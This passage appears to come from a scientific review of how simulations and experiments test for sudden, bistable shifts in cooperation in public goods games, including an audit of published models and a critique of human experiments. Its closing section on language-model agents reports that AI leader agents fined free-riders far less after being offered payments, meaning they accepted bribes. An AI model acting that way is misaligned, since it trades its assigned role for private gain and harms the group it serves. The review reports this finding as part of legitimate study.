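Grassberger and colleagues followed the two peaks in networks of up to N = 67 million nodes. Under the product rule, the upper peak's position falls as N^−0.04 and the lower peak's as N^−0.27. Because the lower peak falls faster, the distance between them grows at first and shrinks only in larger networks. A tenfold increase in network size lowers the upper peak's position by 9 per cent, and halving that position takes a network about 31 million times larger.

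The two peaks appear because each run reaches its threshold at a slightly different number of links, so at a fixed number of links some runs already have a large cluster and others do not. *Explosive Percolation Obeys Standard Finite-Size Scaling in an Event-based Ensemble* (2023) avoids the problem by measuring each run at its own transition.

A bistable game can also fail to show two peaks. Under a shared fine with n = 5, c = 1 and I = 0.5, the tipping fraction is 0.52. If every player starts as a cooperator with probability one half, more than a third of runs with 100 players start above the tipping fraction, and the plot shows two peaks. With 10,000 players, fewer than one run in 10,000 starts above it. Nearly all runs then end in defection and the second peak disappears, although both states are stable at every population size. To find both states, the researcher has to vary the starting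 level deliberately.

Runs that end with the same level of cooperation may also differ in which players cooperate. *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games* compares pairs of runs player by player and calculates their overlap, the share of players who ended with the same strategy. The overlap is 1 for identical states and about one half for unrelated states at 50 per cent cooperation. When the members of every triple were also linked in pairs, the overlaps spread broadly around intermediate values, which shows that the runs had settled in many different arrangements.

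### Repeating the simulation at several sizes

Finite-size scaling compares populations of different sizes and extrapolates to an infinite one. The table lists what should happen near the transition as the number of players or nodes, N, grows.

| Quantity | Discontinuous transition | Ordinary continuous transition | Explosive percolation, product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two peaks | Settles at the size of the jump | Shrinks to zero, if there are two peaks | Grows, then shrinks as N^−0.04 |
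| Valley between the peaks | Deepens | Usually does not deepen | Deepens |
| Width of the transition | Shrinks roughly as 1/N | Shrinks more slowly | Shrinks roughly as N^−0.5 |
| Largest value of N × the variance of the order parameter | Grows in proportion to N | Grows more slowly | Grows roughly as N^0.92 |

The last row covers fluctuations. If half the runs end at 0 and half at 50 per cent cooperation, the variance between runs is 1/16 at any population size, so N times the variance grows in proportion to N. In a continuous transition the variance shrinks as N grows, so N times the variance grows more slowly than N. The two exponents, 1 and 0.92, are hard to tell apart without a very wide range of population sizes. The distance between the peaks is therefore the most informative of the four quantities, and the valley is the least.

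Ordinary continuous transitions are much easier to recognise. Many lattice games in which one strategy dies out gradually should belong to the directed percolation class, which also describes the spread of infections. For two-dimensional lattices in this class, the surviving strategy's share at the threshold falls by about 42 per cent each time the lattice's side length doubles, so three or four doublings are enough to show that there is no gap.

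Civilini and colleagues ran the fullest test of this kind among the cooperation models. For each population size, they found the share of three-player games at which fluctuations peaked. They plotted these shares against 1/N and extended a fitted line to an infinite population. This gave a threshold of about one third, the same as their equation for a well-mixed population. The agreement is stronger evidence than the scaling alone, because sizes of 300 to about 2,700 cover far too narrow a range to rule out a gap that shrinks as slowly as the one in explosive percolation.

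Larger populations also need longer runs, because the average time a well-mixed bistable population takes to switch states by chance grows exponentially with population size N. If the run length stays fixed as N increases, the results show which state the population started near instead of its long-run state.

### Letting two states compete on a lattice

On a lattice, the researcher can fill one half with each of two states and watch the border between them. The procedure has three steps:

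1. Run each half separately, with no copying across the border, until both have settled.
2. Allow copying across the border and measure how fast it moves.
3. Repeat at other values of the parameter until the border stands still.

In a discontinuous transition, the two halves still have different levels of cooperation at the point where the border between them stops moving, whereas in a continuous one that difference shrinks to zero. The border needs to be straight because a small round cluster can shrink even when its strategy would win along a straight line. This method locates the transition point more reliably than a random start, but it does not work in a well-mixed population or on a network of random long-range links, where there is no border to follow.

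With three or more strategies, there are more than two states to compare. Without mutation, a strategy that has died out cannot return, so every outcome of a game with fewer strategies is also a possible outcome of the full game. Defectors, free-riders and punishers can form three uniform states, three mixtures of two strategies and one or more mixtures of all three. György Szabó, Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc compare these "sub-solutions" by dividing a large lattice into blocks, letting each settle into a different sub-solution, and then allowing copying between blocks. The sub-solution that spreads through the lattice is the stable one. A transition occurs where a different sub-solution becomes stable or where one of the stable sub-solution's strategies dies out.

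Szolnoki and colleagues found that simulations with random starts can settle into the wrong stable state. In their pool-punishment model at r = 3.5 and a fee of 0.4, the stable state for fines between 0.607 and 0.660 is a cycle. Free-riders invade mixed areas of punishers and defectors, defectors replace the free-riders, and the mixed areas expand again. From a random start, the free-riders nearly always die out early, even on lattices of more than 5,000 by 5,000 players, leaving only punishers and defectors. Yet a block of free-riders as small as 10 by 10 can invade that mixture and start the cycle.

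At some other fees, raising the fine turns this cycle directly into another, in which punishers no longer mix with defectors and the three strategies replace one another individually. Snapshots of the lattice reveal that transition, but the shares of the strategies and the correlations between neighbours do not show it clearly. With this method, the researcher may also take the wrong state for the stable one if the list of candidates leaves out a sub-solution.

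### Transitions in which a strategy can die out

When players only copy one another, every finite population eventually reaches an absorbing state in which one strategy has died out, so an average over a very long run reflects only that final state. Civilini and colleagues used the quasi-stationary distribution, which describes the population while both strategies survive. It can be computed by storing earlier states of the run and restarting from a random one whenever a strategy dies out. In well-mixed populations and on some random networks, the peaks of this distribution approach the stable equilibria of the replicator equation as the population grows. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* uses the same method to locate mixed states on scale-free hypergraphs.

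The way cooperation declines over time also helps to distinguish the two kinds of transition. At a directed-percolation threshold on a two-dimensional lattice, cooperation falls as time to the power −0.45, so it is about eight times lower after 10,000 steps than after 100. Near a discontinuous collapse, cooperation levels off, often for a long time, and then drops suddenly. Because the drop comes at a different time in each run, an average over runs can look like a gradual decline.

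A third method tests whether a single player with a different strategy can invade. *First carrot, then stick* runs its model from one cooperator among defectors and again from one defector among cooperators. Where both invasions fail, full cooperation and full defection are each stable against a single player, but this does not show which state would win. A cluster of cooperators can grow where a lone cooperator dies out, so a test with single players can make full defection look more stable than it is.

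### Errors to look for

Five errors recur in simulations of cooperation:

1. Using a single starting mixture. In a bistable game, the plotted jump occurs where the tipping fraction crosses the starting level, as it does under a shared fine.
2. Sampling the parameter too coarsely. In the self-returning game with n = 5 and a mutation rate of 0.001, cooperation is 5 per cent at r = 4.9 and 95 per cent at r = 5.1. A plot with only these points shows a jump, although the curve passes smoothly through 50 per cent at r = 5.
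3. Stopping too early. Where two strategies earn almost the same, the time to settle is inversely proportional to the payoff difference, so a measurement ten times closer to a neutral step needs runs about ten times longer. Perc points out that even his runs at fines of 1.99 and 2.01 were comparatively far from the transition.
4. Averaging runs that end in opposite states. If half the runs end at 0 and half at 100 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, a level that no population reached. Some diagrams in *First carrot, then stick* have a narrow band of intermediate values for this reason, and the authors explain that the band shows how often the first cooperator survived, not a mixture of strategies.
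5. Using a population so small that chance eliminates a strategy. At r = 5 in the plain game, neither strategy has an advantage. A well-mixed population of N players that starts half and half and copies by the Fermi rule becomes uniform after about 1.4N steps on average, where each player has one chance to copy per step. With 100 players that is about 140 steps. A histogram of final states then has two peaks, at 0 and 100 per cent, in a game with no bistability.

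### An audit of the main models

The table lists the tests behind the main claims of a jump. "Algebra" means the researchers derived the jump from equations. A population of 1,600 by 1,600 players is listed as 2.56 million.

| Model | Parameter varied | What jumps | Tests reported | Tests missing | Largest population | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasaki and colleagues, compulsory game with shared fines | Budget I | Cooperation, from 0 to 100% | Stability of each equilibrium | None needed for the equations | Infinite | Algebra |
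| *First carrot, then stick*, fines alone | Budget I | Cooperation, from 0 to 100% | Starts from one cooperator and from one defector | Scan; scaling with size | 10,000 on the lattice | Algebra if well mixed, simulation on the lattice |
| Perc | Fine | Punishers replace free-riders | Runs on both sides of the threshold; comparison with equal payoffs | Scan; scaling with size | 2.56 million | Simulation, with the threshold from algebra |
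| Szolnoki and colleagues | Fine | Full defection gives way to full punishment, among others | Competition between sub-solutions; prepared starts | Scan; scaling of the gap | 25 million | Simulation |
| Hintze and Adami | Factor r | Cooperation, from low to high | Scan, averaged over 100 runs | Scans at several speeds; scaling with size | 1,024 | Algebra for the thresholds, simulation for the loop |
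| Civilini and colleagues | Share of three-player games | A stable state with at least 50% cooperation appears | Many starting levels; quasi-stationary distribution; scaling with size | Scan | 1,500 in the main runs, about 2,700 in the scaling | Algebra if well mixed, simulation on hypergraphs |
| *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* | Factor r | Cooperation, from a mixture to 100% | Comparison with equations; quasi-stationary distribution | Scan; scaling with size | 12,000 well mixed, 2,400 on hypergraphs | Algebra if well mixed, simulation on hypergraphs |
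| *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games* | Factor r | Cooperation, from low to high | Scan; 3,000 final states; overlap between runs | Scaling beyond two similar sizes | 800 in the scans | Simulation |
| Li, Ling and colleagues, tax evasion | Factor r and the fine | Tax payment, from none to complete | None that separates a jump from a steep curve | All | 2,500 citizens | Simulation |

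The algebra for well-mixed populations is the strongest evidence here because it needs no extrapolation. The lattice results are harder to rank. Perc's two runs alone could not rule out a steep continuous change, but the payoffs of punishers and free-riders can, because their ranking reverses at the threshold whatever the proportions of the two strategies.

The jump from full defection to full punishment in the model of Szolnoki and colleagues also has support beyond the plotted curve. At lower fees, the two states are separated by a range of fines at which defectors and punishers coexist. This range shrinks linearly as the fee rises and reaches zero at a fee of 0.212. Above that fee, there is no mixed state between them, so cooperation has to jump from 0 to 100 per cent.

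The scans in *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games* give weaker evidence about large populations. The loop did not shrink between 500 and 800 players, but a gap that shrank as N^−0.04 would lose only 2 per cent over that range. The main runs last 150,000 single-player updates. If the scans were as long, each player had about 300 chances to copy in the smaller population and 190 in the larger one, and the shorter time to settle could itself keep the loop wide. For the network with random triples, the well-mixed equations are a better reason to believe in the jump, since they predict two stable states over a wide range of r. The paper has no comparable equation for the network in which every triple also has pair links.

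The published runs of the tax model all started from the same kind of mixture. To test whether two outcomes are stable at the same r, the same lattices could be run both from full compliance with fair regulators and from full evasion with corrupt ones, with a few random changes of strategy in each case. If the two starts always led to the same level of compliance, runs on larger lattices with a finer grid of r would show whether the steep part of the curve becomes vertical.

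## What experiments with people and AI agents show

A direct test of the jump would raise the fine in small steps for many groups and lower it in small steps for many others. In the others-only game with five players, a contribution of 1 and a shared fine, half the groups could start with a budget of I = 0.1 that rises by 0.1 every five rounds until it reaches 1.1. The other half would start at 1.1 and go down to 0.1 in the same steps, so each group would play 55 rounds. If the theory is right, the first half will keep defecting until the budget is close to 1, and the second half will keep cooperating until it is close to 0.2. At I = 0.5, the first half would therefore defect and the second half would cooperate, even though the rules are the same.

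As a control, some groups would play ten rounds per step, which would show whether the gap is only a delay. Another control would spend the same budget on shared rewards, which should remove the gap. Players would need to meet new partners each round, because the models assume random groups and people who stay together can build up trust. This is expensive, since a pool of 20 players who keep regrouping counts as one independent observation, so 20 observations require 400 people.

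People also rarely begin as defectors. Most contribute about half of their money at first and less as the game goes on (Dong, Zhang and Tao, 2016, *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game*). The rising scan should therefore start only after contributions have fallen.

The closest experiments each lack some of this, because they either compare a few settings across different groups or switch an incentive on and off once.

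### Choosing between institutions

The model of Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues predicts that pool punishment wins if the pool also fines second-order free-riders, and that peer punishment wins otherwise. *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 238 students in Vienna, who played 50 rounds in 18 groups of 12 to 14. Before each round, every player chose either to play the others-only game without punishment, with peer punishment or with pool punishment, or to stay out and receive 0.5. Contributing cost 1, and r was 3. Peer punishers paid 0.5 for each defector they fined, while pool punishers paid 0.5 in advance. Either way, each punisher took 1 from each offender.

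In nine groups, the pool fined only defectors, and none of these groups settled on pool punishment. Players who chose the pool game paid into the fund in only 54 of 1,149 decisions. In the other nine groups, the pool also fined second-order free-riders, and six groups settled on pool punishment and three on peer punishment. Players in these groups contributed in 88 per cent of their decisions, compared with 49 per cent in the first nine.

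The prediction held, but the experiment cannot locate a threshold or show hysteresis, because the rule on free-riders was either present or absent throughout each group's game. Under identical rules, the groups split six to three. Both outcomes may be stable, or three groups may still have been changing, since peer punishment was still slowly losing players. The share of players choosing the pool rose from 36 to 63 per cent, mostly in the first 20 rounds, but this is an average over nine groups and could hide sudden changes in each.

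In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues studied how people would come to accept the stricter rule of fining tax evaders as well as defectors. They recruited 125 students in Kiel and put them in 25 groups of five. Players could pay a tax to fund an authority, which needed only one taxpayer and fined players €1 for each offence. In the first 20 rounds, every group tried both an authority that fined only defectors and one that also fined tax evaders. In rounds 11 to 20, cooperation was 61 per cent when only defectors were fined and 97 per cent when tax evaders were fined too. Average earnings per round were €0.63 and €0.86 respectively.

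Fifteen groups each held one binding majority vote on which authority they would have for the last 15 rounds, and 12 of them chose the stricter one. In the other ten groups, each player picked an authority in each of those rounds and played only with those who had picked the same one. Only two of these groups began with at least half their members under the stricter authority.

A binding vote moves the whole group at once, so nobody has to accept the stricter rule alone. In the models, this would take the group past the tipping fraction in one step. But even in groups without a vote, the share of players under the stricter authority rose from 20 per cent in the first five rounds to 55 per cent in the last five, which looks more like slow learning than a barrier. The vote also bound players for 15 rounds, which alone may have made them think further ahead.

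### What happens when an incentive ends

Two experiments tracked contributions after an incentive had ended. In *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference* (Nakagawa, Lefebvre and Stenger, 2022), groups of four played five rounds without an incentive, ten with one, and 15 more without it. Forty people could punish one another, 40 received a message urging them to contribute, and 40 received points of approval from other members. Contributions were highest under punishment but dropped suddenly when it ended. *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* (Lefebvre and Stenger, 2020) found that contributions did not return to their baseline directly after incentives ended, and that the effects of rewards lasted longer than those of sanctions.

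Neither result is much evidence about the jump, because removing a fine altogether puts it below the lower threshold, where the models also predict a collapse. Testing for hysteresis would require cutting the fine only partway, to a level inside the bistable range.

A better place to look is a game that has several stable outcomes without any incentive, such as the minimum-effort game, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. Nakagawa and colleagues cite two experiments of this kind. In one, reducing the incentive hardly changed behaviour, while in the other, effort returned to its earlier level.

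### When voting costs money

Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026), in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, looked directly for two stable states. In their online experiment, 380 people in 76 groups of five played 25 rounds. Each round, every player received 10 units and chose how many to put into a pot, which the experimenters doubled. In 58 groups, the players then voted on who should get the pot: those who had contributed at least the average, those who had contributed at most the average, or everyone equally. Players could abstain, and voting cost 0, 1 or 3 units, depending on the group. The other 18 groups always shared the pot equally.

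The vote can reverse the incentive to contribute. Suppose four players put in 10 units each and the fifth puts in nothing. If the group votes to reward contributors, the four split the pot of 80, getting 20 each, and the fifth gets no share. If it votes to reward low contributors, the fifth gets all 80. Contributors gain from the first rule and free-riders from the second, so either rule can keep enough support to last. In the experiment's evolutionary model, when voting costs little or nothing, a population can end up under either rule, depending on where it starts.

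| Condition | Groups | Mean contribution, out of 10 | Abstention | Abstainers' return from the pot minus voters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no vote | 18 | 3.88 | – | – |
| Free voting | 18 | 6.99 | 2.4% | −3.48 |
| Voting costs 1 | 21 | 6.44 | 26.7% | −0.14 |
| Voting costs 3 | 19 | 5.12 | 40.0% | +1.84 |

The last column covers rounds in which a group had both voters and abstainers, and it subtracts the cost of voting from the voters' return.

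When voting was free, the groups split in the late rounds into some that strongly supported rewarding contributors and others that gave it little support. The split was less robust when voting cost 1 or 3 units. Of the results from these experiments, this split comes closest to showing bistability, and it appears where the model predicts bistability.

Other explanations remain possible. The free-voting condition had only 18 groups, and none of the six preregistered hypotheses concerned bistability. Some groups may have ended with high contributions because they had more generous members, since players who contributed more in the first round also contributed more later in every condition. Majority rule also increases the differences between groups, because changing one vote out of five can redirect the entire pot. A stronger test would impose one of the two rules on each group at random for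 a few rounds and then let the groups vote freely. If both rules persisted in similar groups, the starting point would be the cause.

The experiment found no threshold in the cost of voting. Mean contributions fell by 0.55 for the first unit of cost and by 0.66 for each of the next two, which is close to a straight line, but the experiment tested only three cost levels and could easily have missed a jump. Each group faced the same cost throughout, so the experiment did not test for hysteresis. Groups that had to pay also started with 25 or 75 units of credit to cover the cost, and Salahshour and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this credit from that of the cost itself. They describe a gradual thinning of the electorate rather than an abrupt takeover by free-riders.

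### Two paths in Honduran villages

The largest of these studies, *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), had no institution. In it, 2,591 adults in 134 villages played ten rounds of a public goods game in fixed, anonymous groups of five from the same village. Each player received 12 lempiras per round, in a region where people typically earn about 50 a day, and each group's contributions doubled in value before being shared out.

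Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, while the spread between players grew by almost a quarter. After the third round, the distribution of contributions had two peaks. Papamichalis and colleagues fitted a model in which each player is in one of two hidden states, a low one with an average contribution of 4.1 and a high one with an average of 9.1. The probability of staying in the same state from one round to the next was 0.991 for the low state and 0.974 for the high state.

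They interpret this as a bifurcation into two lasting paths, with a tipping point at 5.75 lempiras and a critical mass of about 60 per cent. The divergence is well documented, but the evidence for a tipping point is weak.

The figure of 5.75 comes from the average change in a player's contribution between rounds. Players below 5.75 tended to give more in the next round, and players above it tended to give less. Contributions move towards a stable level in this way, whereas they would move away from a tipping point. Ordinary variation can produce the same pattern, because an unusually high contribution is likely to be followed by a lower one.

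The two states persist over ten rounds but may not be permanent. If players kept switching at the estimated rates, about 26 per cent would eventually be in the high state, whichever state they started in, and half of any initial difference would disappear in about 20 rounds. Two stable outcomes could exist only if the switching rates depended on what the other players do.

The critical mass applies to whole villages. A village was more likely than not to finish high if more than 60 per cent of its players contributed above 5.75 lempiras in the first round. A general decline in contributions could explain the 60 per cent figure. Across all villages, the share of players who gave at least 6 lempiras fell from 59 per cent in the first round to 48 per cent in the last. If "finishing high" means that about half the players or more end above the line, a village with this average decline of 11 percentage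 points would need to start at about 60 per cent. Each village's players were also split into about four groups that never interacted during the game, so feedback during play could not create a threshold for the whole village.

Most of the variation left after accounting for measured traits came from lasting differences between individuals, and little came from differences between villages. Some people may give more than others whatever group they are in, which would produce two peaks in giving even if the group did not have two stable states.

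Papamichalis and colleagues also estimate that when the other members gave 1 lempira more in one round, a player gave about 1 more in the next. They try to isolate this effect by using the group's behaviour two rounds earlier, but in a fixed group, whatever raised contributions then may still be raising them. If the estimate is right, one-for-one matching would keep a group at whatever level it has reached, so early differences would last, but it would not push groups away from the middle. Such matching also fits poorly with the paper's theory, in which the population splits in two because players dislike contributing the same as everyone else.

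The study cannot show an incentive threshold or hysteresis because it did not vary any incentive. Randomly placing a few committed contributors in some groups would show whether the early majority causes the later cooperation. This would resemble the random seeding that Papamichalis and colleagues propose for future work.

### Do people copy those who earn more?

Almost all the models assume that players copy others who earn more, and in some games this assumption creates the two outcomes. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, people played a prisoner's dilemma on a 13 by 13 lattice. When the researchers simulated the game with players who always copied their best-paid neighbour, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100 per cent, depending on the starting conditions. The simulations never produced the level of cooperation seen among the real players.

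Dong and colleagues analysed 792 people who played 50 rounds in fixed groups of four. In most groups, an institution fined one member, rewarded one member, or did both each round, based on contributions. The researchers found no significant evidence that players copied the best-paid member of their group. A player's own last contribution and the average of the other three predicted the player's next contribution well, and being fined or rewarded had almost no further effect. Players who were fined gave more afterwards, but mainly because they had been giving less than the others and moved towards them.

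Suppose each of a group's four members sets their next contribution by putting a weight b₁ on their own last contribution and b₂ on the others' average. The group's average is then multiplied by b₁ + b₂ each round. If the sum is 0.98, contributions fall by 63 per cent over 50 rounds, and if it is 1 they stay constant. The direction of change is the same at every level of cooperation, so this rule has no tipping fraction. A fine that pushed the sum past 1 would produce a neutral step. Dong and colleagues found that b₂ was between 0.52 and 0.55 with or without incentives, while fines raised b₁. The sum was close to 1 in most groups with fines and below 1 in most groups without them.

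This calculation is incomplete because a linear regression can only fit a linear rule. People who match others could still produce two stable levels if they respond more than one-for-one over some middle range of contributions, for example by contributing only when most of the group does. The fines in these experiments ranged from 16 to 25.6 units, when income was 20 per round, and that range is too narrow to search for a threshold.

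Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about copying. Of 2,850 changes of strategy, 70.6 per cent were to one that was earning more at the time, and 1,700 were to the highest-earning one. They classified 79 per cent of the players as social learners. But someone with a poor strategy will often switch to a better one by chance. In the lattice experiment, too, more than 70 per cent of actions were consistent with imitating the best neighbour, and *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* warns that random choices can look like copying when there are only two actions.

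The settings differ in ways that could explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues showed their players the payoff of every strategy after each round and gave them 15 seconds to choose in a complicated game, which makes copying the easy option. Payoffs also mattered in the voting experiment, where active voters who earned less than the rest of their group were more likely to abstain in the next round. The effect may be weak, though. In the version of the evolutionary model that best matched the experiment, a payoff advantage of 10 units, a player's whole income for a round, makes a strategy only 8 per cent more likely to spread. The researchers chose this version by searching for parameters that reproduced the main patterns, so it is not an independent estimate of the effect.

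Hiding the payoffs is a cleaner way to test whether people copy success. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) reports an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, with and without information about the others' gains. If people copy success, they should switch between cooperating and defecting differently in the two conditions. A direct test of the jump to cooperation could easily include the same comparison.

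The doubts about copying matter most for the results on networks, which depend on players imitating successful clusters. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed how 400 people played on small lattices, in 15 groups with fixed neighbours and ten whose neighbours changed after every interaction. People changed strategy in consistent ways, but not in ways that promote cooperation. Dong and colleagues add that experiments on fixed networks have rarely produced cooperative outcomes, and suggest that the models fail here because they rely on payoff-based copying. Thresholds from lattice simulations are therefore a poor guide to how real neighbours would behave.

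### Language-model agents

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven language-model agents choose in each of 15 rounds between a group with rewards and punishments and one without. Some models kept contributions high, with Llama-3.3-70B averaging 18.7 tokens out of 20, while o1-mini averaged 5.4. Others fluctuated or followed a fixed strategy. The strength of punishment never changed, so the study cannot show whether cooperation jumps at some level of punishment. It is also doubtful that such agents can stand in for people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), an option to punish lowered the agents' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens but raised people's by about 12.

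Baltaji and Varshney (2026) varied a leader's power to fine in *When Transparency Backfires*. They ran 4,320 games of 15 rounds in which one of five agents could fine the others, with a budget three times as large in half the games. With only two budget levels, the experiment cannot distinguish a jump in cooperation from a gradual rise, and the main comparisons average over both levels. The experiment is more informative about bribes. When agents could offer the leader payments, leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna fined free-riders far less if they had offered a payment. The "phase transitions" in the title of *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* refer to a different kind of change, the point at which a group has invested enough for its project to start paying returns.
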